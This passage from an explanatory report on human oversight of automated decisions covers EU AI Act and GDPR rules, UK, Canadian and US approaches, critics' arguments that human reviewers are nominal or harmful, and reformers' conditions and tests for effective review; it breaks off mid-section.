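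A provider or deployer that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the cap is the lower of the two. Even if the bank's overseer lacked training, the Act does not invalidate the loan refusal.

### When the European duties begin

None of these oversight duties binds the bank yet. They were due to apply to systems like its own from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

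The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, hiring, education, policing and the administration of justice. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The postponement covers the duties of both providers and deployers.

The EU's official explanation for delaying the oversight duties is that the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that many of the standards and guidelines are still in development. The EU has therefore not withdrawn its reasons for the duties, and the wording of Article 14 still requires effective oversight.

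Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a scoring system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A bank that installs such a system in November 2027 could use it for years. Cooley, another law firm, gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date was the limit for older systems in public use, so it is safer not to read it as a general extension for new ones.

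The 2026 regulation also relaxed employers' duty on "AI literacy", the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Employers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of it among staff who work with AI. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Article 26 still makes the stricter demand for competent overseers, but only for high-risk systems and only from the later dates.

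The other change concerns products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including those in Article 14. Machinery has moved to its own rules, which must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by August 2028. The rules on what the overseer of a medical scanner or an industrial robot must be able to do may eventually be outside the AI Act.

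### What a person can demand under the GDPR

Until December 2027, the woman's main protection against an automatic refusal is Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban, with listed exceptions, on exclusively automated decisions.

If the bank relies on the exception for contract or consent, human review normally comes after the refusal, and she has to ask for it. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require human intervention to be one of them. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health data. In all these cases the bank must tell her that the decision is automated and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. She can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and the authority can fine the bank up to €20 million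 or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The two laws complement each other fairly well in principle. A bank that chooses a human on the loop may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but its unreviewed refusals are still solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The applicant can therefore request a human review, which the AI Act does not guarantee.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the Article 22 right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. The draft would also let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition. Replacing a ban that has three exceptions with a permission in three cases can matter when it is unclear whether a decision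 qualifies, and the contract clause would remove one of the better arguments against automating a loan refusal.

Member states appear to have resisted the change to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, seems to have dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers that position, from the definition of personal data to cookies, but does not mention automated decisions. Negotiations with the European Parliament begin only once Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.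 Article 22 applies unchanged in the meantime.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and the United States

The UK has already made a change like the one the Commission proposed, and has gone further. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. For most personal data, a British bank can now automate a significant decision if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It no longer has to rely on a contract, consent or a specific law. The safeguards must include telling the applicant about the decision and letting her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Significant automated decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, are still prohibited, with exceptions.

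An applicant who knows her rights may notice little difference, since she can ask for a human under either law. The difference is greater for people who never ask, because EU law makes the bank justify automation before it begins, while British law mostly relies on the applicant to object afterwards. The reform keeps the right to ask for a human but makes automation much easier.

Canada's federal government decides whether to require a human based on how serious and reversible a decision's effects are. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not banks, and covers systems that help officials decide as well as systems that decide alone. Before using one, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system an impact level from I to IV. At levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct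 human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision.

This design has an advantage over the European rule, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, because a department cannot escape the directive by adding an official who signs the output. It also spares officials from reviewing thousands of trivial decisions. But if a department underestimates its system's impact when it fills in the questionnaire, it also reduces the human's role.

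The United States has no general federal law that entitles people to a human reviewer, but federal agencies have rules of their own. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure suitable human oversight and give affected people access to timely human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver. The legislative framework that the White House published in 2026 only makes recommendations to Congress, including that federal law override some state rules on AI, and places no duty on banks or insurers.

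States have filled part of the gap. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 1 January 2025, health insurers may not let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision, considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. Of these rules, the Act comes closest to the Belgian panel's demand that AI inform doctors rather than decide for them, although the professional works for the insurer's side and may never meet the patient.

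California's privacy regulator has taken a lighter approach to other significant decisions, such as those on jobs and housing. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making must generally let people opt out. In many cases a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

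The rules therefore give the human different tasks. Under the upper levels of Canada's rules, California's insurance law and the EU's biometric check, a decision or action can't go ahead without a person. Outside that check, Article 14 requires that someone be able to step in. The European and British data protection rules provide a person mainly when the applicant asks for one.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who must be able to do what | At which moment | What follows if they cannot |
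|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The deployer's overseers can understand, override and stop the system | While the system is in use | Fines for the provider or deployer |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Two competent people verify the match, with exceptions for police and borders | Before any action on the match | The deployer may not act on the match |
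| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | A person can reconsider a solely automated decision based on contract or consent | Usually afterwards, on request | Complaint, court action or fine |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D (in force) | A person can intervene in a significant solely automated decision | Usually afterwards, on request | Complaint, court action or fine |
| Canada's directive, levels III and IV (in force) | An official makes the final decision | Before the decision takes effect | The department breaches government policy, and the person can use existing appeals |
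| US federal agencies, high-impact AI (in force) | Staff can oversee and intervene, and people can appeal where appropriate | During use and afterwards | The agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |
| California, health insurance (in force) | A licensed clinician decides on medical necessity | Before a denial, delay or change of care | The state regulator can penalise the insurer |

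## The critics' case against relying on a human reviewer

The rules in the last section assume that a person in the process makes decisions safer. Critics have two arguments against this. One is that reviewers cannot do what the rules require, so the requirement reassures people without protecting them. The other is that reviewers who can overrule a system can do harm by using that power when the system is right more often than they are. The same reviewer can make both kinds of mistake. A loan officer can accept a wrong score because nothing looks amiss, and depart from a correct one because an applicant sounded nervous on the phone.

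### Green's argument from 41 policies

The 41 policies Green surveyed consist of 23 proposed or enacted laws, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 manuals, policies and court rulings on disputed American risk assessment tools. Some of these tools estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Another, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate. Green sorted the policies by what they require of the human and objected to each kind.

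| What the policy asks for | Number | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits or safeguards on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 | A token reviewer can satisfy the wording, and most disputed public systems already leave the final decision to a person |
| Human discretion over the system's advice | 14 | Canada's directive | People tend to override the system in the wrong cases |
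| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines the term, and what it usually involves either does not help or is very hard to achieve |

Policies on meaningful human involvement generally call for reviewers who are free to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that freedom to disagree helps little when people disagree in the wrong cases, that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

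The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials regard a system as too error-prone, biased or inflexible to make a serious decision alone.
2. They allow its use on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
3. People cannot reliably correct the system's errors, bias or inflexibility.
4. The condition therefore leaves most of the danger in place.
5. The condition nevertheless makes the system more acceptable and directs blame for its failures towards the person overseeing it.
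6. Oversight policies therefore help faulty systems into use and shield the people who chose them.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, an empirical claim. Green bases it on research about automation in general, experiments with predictive algorithms, and studies of police and judges, but acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. In Allegheny County, for example, staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight, but doubts that it could remove the problem. Institutions usually buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, a task Green thinks is harder than making a prediction.

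That seems too general. The loan officer who hears about the hospital stay only needs to notice a fact that the scoring system never received. For cases like this, Green argues that if an algorithm ignores something important, its owners should change it or stop using it. A bank could add a field for hospital stays, but it could hardly add one for everything an applicant might put in a letter.

The claim in step 5 is also empirical, and Green supports it with cases rather than measurements. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular,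 because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may only accompany sentences judges would have passed anyway. Pointing to the judge's discretion allowed the court to approve the tool without settling its doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness.

Austria's public employment service similarly used human review to defend an algorithm for assessing job seekers. It had promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raised its limitations, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that argues this way can take credit for the system's successes and hold its employees responsible for its failures. Green thinks this would be a problem even if the employees were good at catching errors, and therefore wants agencies to justify a system publicly before they adopt it.

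### The person nearest the failure

The panels' best reason for wanting a reviewer was that somebody should be accountable. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) shows how this can go wrong. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by folding in a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

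Elish developed the idea partly from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Elish does not deny that this made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had put up with clogged pipes for weeks rather than shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error.

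Elish writes that a person may end up in the crumple zone accidentally or intentionally, and that news coverage helps to put them there because an operator's mistake is easier to describe than a badly designed system. An officer who signs two hundred refusals in an afternoon is in a similar position, because the signature makes the officer look like the person who decided, even if someone else set the cut-off and the workload. The law can reduce the danger by penalising others, as the AI Act does by fining providers and deployers, but a bank could still dismiss the officer.

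### Adding a human without saying what for

A reviewer is more likely to end up with this kind of blame if nobody has said what the job is. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers rarely do. They list nine roles that a human in the loop might have:

- correcting errors, bias, or outputs that do not fit an unusual case;
- acting as a backstop when the system breaks down;
- giving reasons for a decision;
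- protecting the dignity of the person it affects;
- carrying legal or moral responsibility;
- standing in for other people and their values, or serving as proof that something has been done;
- slowing the process down;
- keeping a job in human hands;
- helping users deal with the system.

Most of the panels' reasons for wanting a human appear on this list, and one person may not be able to serve all of them. An officer who listens to applicants needs time for long telephone calls, while one who looks for faulty scores needs to compare hundreds of files and may never need to speak to anyone. Unless the bank knows which job it wants done, it can't choose the right person or tell whether that person is succeeding.

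Crootof and colleagues trace much of the carelessness to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers expect a combination to have both people's skill with unusual situations and machines' skill with repetition, but combining them also creates new problems, especially when control passes from one to the other. The US road safety regulator found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of a car less than a second before a crash. Although people are better at improvising in an emergency, no driver can do anything useful in that time.

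The critics used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. They objected, among other things, that it mentioned an overseer's competence, training and authority only in its preamble. The final Act requires deployers to ensure that overseers have all three, so that objection no longer holds. But the Act's general aim of reducing risk still doesn't make clear whether the loan officer's main job is to catch wrong scores, hear the applicant or answer for the refusal.

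Crootof and colleagues take no side on which decisions to automate, explaining that they generally cannot agree with each other about it. They do not conclude that machines should decide alone.

### Why a nominal human can pay

Some organisations have a reason to add a human reviewer who changes no decisions. A bank's duties under Article 22 of the GDPR, for instance, apply only to refusals that are "solely" automated. If the bank refuses 10,000 applications a year and pays an officer to spend twenty seconds confirming each refusal, the work takes about 56 hours a year, which is probably much cheaper than offering every refused applicant a proper review.

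European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, so on their reading a bank whose officer signs letters without properly reviewing the files would still be breaking the law. The bank would be tempted to do it anyway, because an applicant who receives a signed letter cannot see how long the officer looked at her file.

Crootof and colleagues find similar incentives in American law. Software that supports a health professional's decision can avoid medical device approval if its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for its advice. When Duke University built a system to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, its team worked with regulators to make sure that it qualified as decision support. This was lawful, and the doctors may have examined every alert carefully, but the exemption does not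 require professionals to carry out the review.

Liability can have the same effect. Although the law is unsettled, a doctor who follows an algorithm's wrong diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the algorithm's developer, so developers have reason to leave the formal diagnosis to a doctor. American courts have also struck down purely algorithmic decisions by public bodies because the procedure was unfair. Adding an official makes a decision harder to challenge on those grounds, even if the official has little influence on it.

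These incentives come from particular rules, not from human review itself. Canada's directive and the AI Act also cover systems that only advise a person, so they do not reward adding a human reviewer in name only in this way.

A nominal human can also be good publicity. Sellers and commentators mention a human in the loop to show a system in the best light and leave out its possible drawbacks. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound kinder to the environment than they are. They suggest that anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" should ask whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the person takes part in decisions, they suggest also asking what effect the person has and whether there is any evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, Wilson and colleagues consider the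 phrase likely to be humanwashing.

This is a useful test, but it can be unfair to an organisation that has a good reviewer but has never measured the results. Wilson and colleagues also do not establish how common humanwashing is. They propose surveying reviewers and observing their daily work.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, thinks American policymakers are making the more innocent mistake of confusing a person's presence with that person's judgement. Agencies often adopt AI to save time. The same pressure for speed and uniform results makes it sensible for an official to accept the system's output, because questioning it takes effort and brings little reward. This can turn oversight into "procedural theater" without anyone intending to deceive the public.

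### What a human final word can cost

The other argument against human review is that even a diligent and independent reviewer may predict no better than a formula. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts about a person and forms a judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the professional. In several, the professional had all the facts used in the formula and more. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with showing, against many objections, that the choice between the methods was a real problem.

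Later research mostly agreed. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in his 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that there were 136 studies and that no more than 5% favoured the clinician. So neither method had a clear advantage in roughly half of the studies or more.

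These studies set a person against a formula. A reviewer works with the formula's answer already in hand and might, in principle, do better than either alone. Whether this happens depends on how many wrong outputs the reviewer corrects and how many right ones the reviewer spoils. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, review improves accuracy only if

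*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*).

If a system gets 100 out of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors removes 40 of them. But if the same reviewer also wrongly changes 5% of the 900 right answers, that adds 45 errors, and the total rises to 105. With a better system that makes only 20 errors, the same reviewer would remove 8 and add 49, which brings the total to 61, about three times as many as without the review. A reviewer who once helped can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even without getting worse at the job, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

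The calculation weights all mistakes equally, but some are often worse than others. A hospital may accept several false alarms to avoid one missed cancer. It would need to count false alarms and missed cancers separately and decide how much each matters.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that human review often fails this test, and borrows the term "undue process" for a safeguard that makes outcomes worse. Several studies found that when probation officers and other professionals overrode tools that predict reoffending, the predictions became less accurate. Huq also points to the US federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm that the Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

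The sentencing example is the weaker of the two. It shows that judges became less consistent, but not that they became less accurate, because there is no agreed measure of a correct sentence. Some of the variation may have come from judges considering circumstances that the guidelines left out, although Huq doubts it.

Huq adds that reviewing only one kind of outcome can distribute errors unevenly. If a bank follows the European Commission's 1992 advice and has people examine only the refusals, its officers can reverse bad refusals, but nobody will notice a bad approval. A lender might reasonably accept this to protect applicants, but it should do so knowingly.

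### Whether the system should decide alone

Huq considers several possible grounds for a right to have a human make the state's decisions about a person: accuracy, the person's wish to take part and give reasons, the state's duty to judge people individually and rationally, and wider effects on society. Huq finds that none of them justifies a general right and tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The system making the decision would not rely on flawed data, would meet the usual industry standards, and would respect fair procedure, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

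Suppose a hospital's system for reading scans makes fewer mistakes of every important kind, over many thousands of patients, than the hospital's doctors make with or without its help. Requiring a doctor's approval would then harm some patients the system alone would have diagnosed correctly. Nobody would know who they were, but they would be just as ill as the patients the system fails. The requirement would also take up hours the doctors could spend on other patients. Dropping it might even make responsibility clearer, because the hospital and the developer could no longer point to the doctor who signed. Crootof and colleagues mention that IDx-DR, which diagnoses an eye disease without a doctor, carries malpractice insurance for this reason.

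A preference for human judgement can also do harm in less dramatic ways. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. According to Huq, the people who then made the decisions found defective pipes far less often.

Huq accepts that this argument has limits. It works only where there are many similar decisions, enough past data and a measurable outcome, as in reading scans. It doesn't extend to decisions that involve moral judgement, such as what sentence a person deserves.

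Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly to the argument that machines must be better because people decide so badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. On this view, a bank could predict repayment perfectly and still wrong an applicant by never listening to her. Huq replies that human attention is not always respectful. A welfare claimant may find it more humiliating to tell a hurried official her troubles than to fill in a form that a machine will read. The RSA juror who distrusted her employer had a similar reason for preferring an automated system. Concern for dignity is therefore not always a reason to use a human, though it may be a reason to let people choose.

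The argument that human reviewers can handle exceptions is harder for critics to answer. Huq cites the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was found only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that recommends a treatment because it assumes the patient can have a blood transfusion, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one. A doctor who knows this can disregard the recommendation.

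Huq answers that one rescued applicant is weak evidence for a policy, because the same right of review might produce more mistakes elsewhere. That is a fair objection to having officials second-guess every output, but a weaker one to letting people challenge a decision when they can point to a specific fact that the system got wrong or never had. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right of this kind in addition to rules for the system as a whole. A bank could let its system decide and still give the woman with the hospital letter someone to send it to. But she would have to object herself, and Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to do so.

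Scepticism about the human in the loop need not lead to a system without people. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that this European right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, but proposes involving people before, after and above the loop so that they can shape and contest automated decisions.

Michigan's experience with unemployment benefits shows what can happen when a bad system decides alone. Its software, MIDAS, accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. An audit later found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed, as Crootof and colleagues report. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure exactly what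 the reviewers contributed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That was probably an improvement, but a 44% error rate with human review also supports Green's view that some systems should not be used at all.

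## The reformers' case that oversight works when it is designed and tested

Reformers accept much of the evidence that human reviewers perform poorly, but they blame causes that an organisation can change, such as an impossible workload or a screen that leaves out the facts a reviewer needs. They also point to studies in which people did catch a system's errors. They want organisations to design the reviewer's job properly and then check that it works, rather than stop relying on reviewers as critics propose.

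### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the assumption that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They count a reviewer as effective only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not give this power, and neither does an override that colleagues routinely ignore.
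- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: the reviewer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who has not slept may lack it, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

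On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. An officer without the time or information to judge a case is therefore both a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame. People in that position seem to feel this. In an experiment from *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had one.

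Suppose an officer at a benefits agency decides whether to suspend payments. A system scores each claimant's risk of fraud or error, and the officer has to close 60 files a day, or one every eight minutes.

| Condition | What goes wrong | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Payments stop as soon as the score is high, and a supervisor usually reverses any decision to restart them | Payments continue until the officer decides, and a supervisor who disagrees has to give reasons |
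| Epistemic access | The screen shows the score but not that it relies on last year's income, and there is no time to telephone the claimant | The screen shows the data behind the score and their dates, and the officer has time to call |
| Self-control | By the fiftieth file the officer is too tired to concentrate | Fewer files, regular breaks and a mix of tasks |
| Fitting intentions | The officer's appraisal depends on files closed, and agreeing with the score is the quickest way to close one | The agency appraises officers on the quality of a sample of their decisions |

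The quota undermines at least three of the conditions, so fixing only one would achieve little. For example, a better screen would not help an officer who has no time to read it.

The EU's AI Act covers some of these conditions better than others. According to Sterz and colleagues, the abilities and authority that Articles 14 and 26 require overseers to have cover causal power and epistemic access. Little in the Act corresponds directly to fitting intentions, because it regulates conduct rather than motives. Article 14's list also includes interpreting a system's output but omits its input, which is where the mistake lies in the benefits officer's case.

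Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough in a particular setting. An agency could use the list to find obvious faults in an oversight job, but it could not tell from the list alone whether the job would protect anyone once those faults were fixed.

### Measuring oversight by the harm it prevents

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that could settle this. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar and has 20 authors from fields including computer science, psychology and law. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper's measure of effectiveness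 is how far oversight makes harm less likely or less severe.

People can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, they take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they find bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they override bad outputs and leave good ones alone, ideally so that person and system do better together than either would separately. Synergy also limits the harm that reviewers themselves cause, which was the critics' second worry.

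The framework divides this work among several people. At the benefits agency, the officer would handle real-time oversight of individual scores. An analyst responsible for systemic oversight might look at six months of suspensions and discover that the system keeps flagging people who have recently moved house. No officer could see that pattern by reviewing 60 files a day. A compliance officer could then require the agency to retrain the system.

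Measuring reduced harm is a stricter test than checking that a reviewer exists and has had training. The agency would have to compare wrongful suspensions with and without review, and count the correct scores that officers wrongly changed. It would also have to decide what counts as harm. The citizens' panels wanted, among other things, for people to be able to speak to a person. If the agency counts only lost payments as harm, oversight could score well even if no claimant ever does.

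Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who monitors what and who may intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise exposed unclear responsibilities but did not test whether organisations that fill in the template cause less harm.

### Which tools improve decisions

The evidence is most encouraging for two of the tools reformers propose, which are having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output and training them on the system's actual errors. The evidence for showing reviewers explanations of the output is mixed. The case for planting errors to test reviewers, limiting their workload, protecting those who override the system and adding second reviewers rests more on indirect evidence and reasoning.

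The most popular idea is to give reviewers explanations, since a reviewer who knows why a system produced an output should be better able to judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this by giving some participants an AI system's advice with a written explanation and others the advice alone. When the advice was correct, explanations raised the share who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% of participants overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be chance. Overall, explanations improved people's reliance on the advice by two to four percentage points, because they made people more likely to follow good advice. They did not help people recognise bad advice.

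Earlier findings on explanations are mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking their logic. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which explanations of causes helped people notice when a system was unreliable. People were also more likely to question a decision when a visual explanation contradicted a written one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, and recommends judging support by people's performance and recovery from errors as well as by their confidence and trust. An agency that only asked its officers whether they liked the explanations could keep a feature that makes them more confident but no more accurate.

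*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. Asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them the system's answer belongs to the second group. It addresses anchoring, in which a number people have already seen influences their judgement. An officer who sees a high risk score first may notice mainly the facts that fit it.

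Even Green accepts that judging first can improve joint decisions and calls it a promising direction for more research. Sterz and colleagues report that making people spend time thinking about a case before they decide partly counters anchoring, but also makes them less willing to accept the system. That may be acceptable, but a larger drawback is that the officer has to redo most of the original work before seeing the score.

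Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training became better at spotting such errors later. The research doesn't show that they would notice a new kind of error, or that merely warning people about automation bias works. Johann Laux, who co-wrote the framework, describes training that only gives such warnings in a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026). An employer hands the overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box. Laux says the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work.

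The AI Act's remedy for automation bias has a related weakness. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act makes providers responsible for making overseers aware of the bias, and so does too little about the design and context that cause it. For example, the company that sells a scoring system can put a warning on the screen, but the quota is set by the benefits agency that uses the system.

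A supervisor could test officers' attention during normal work by adding fictional files with wrong scores and counting how many the officers catch. Ordinary records cannot supply this figure, because nobody knows how many of the scores that officers accepted were wrong. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes such a gap in automated checks on software that answers questions from a database. Checks with fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kind they covered, and checks by an AI judge stopped 70% to 90%. Together, the checks stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the software had actually produced. This was a test of software, but an agency could similarly overestimate how many real errors its staff catch if the planted ones are too obvious.

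The argument for limiting workloads is that time pressure can make oversight worse. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people in a hurry may follow AI blindly, which makes them faster but less accurate. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the system was weak and concentrating on borderline cases.

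How much a reviewer catches also depends on how much they can check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine. People may behave differently, and a person with more time might spend longer agreeing with the system. The studies support easing severe time pressure, but they do not show that any particular limit on files would improve decisions.

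Protecting people who override a system would remove another reason to agree with it. An officer who must write a report after every override, but not after accepting a score, may accept doubtful scores to avoid the report. Sterz and colleagues raise this possibility but do not measure it. Officials in Allegheny County must justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice. It may prevent both careless overrides and good ones. An agency could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons for a random sample of accepted scores. It should not reward people simply for overriding, because people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed, as Sterz and colleagues note.

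The value of a second reviewer depends heavily on who has to agree. Take the reviewer from the earlier calculation, who corrects 40% of a system's 100 wrong outputs in 1,000 cases but spoils 5% of the right ones. If the agency adds reviewers with the same record who judge independently, the results, with rounding, are as follows:

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left |
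|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 64 | 88 | 124 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 16 | 2 | 86 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 35 | 7 | 71 |

Under the AI Act's rule on remote biometric identification, either of the two reviewers can block a match. This catches the most false matches but also rejects the largest number of correct ones, which is reasonable if a false match is much worse than a missed one. Laux doubts that two people can gain much accuracy by pooling their judgements and suggests adding a third.

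The calculation holds only if the reviewers are independent. Two officers who see the same high score may make the same mistake, and each may count on the other to look closely. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two official overseers. The effect of adding a second reviewer therefore needs to be tested before anyone relies on it as a safeguard.

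### Testing and distrusting the institution

Green would not let an agency rely on any of these tools without evidence that they work with the system it wants to use. This requirement is part of a proposal to replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way of regulating government algorithms. The agency would have to make its case in two stages.

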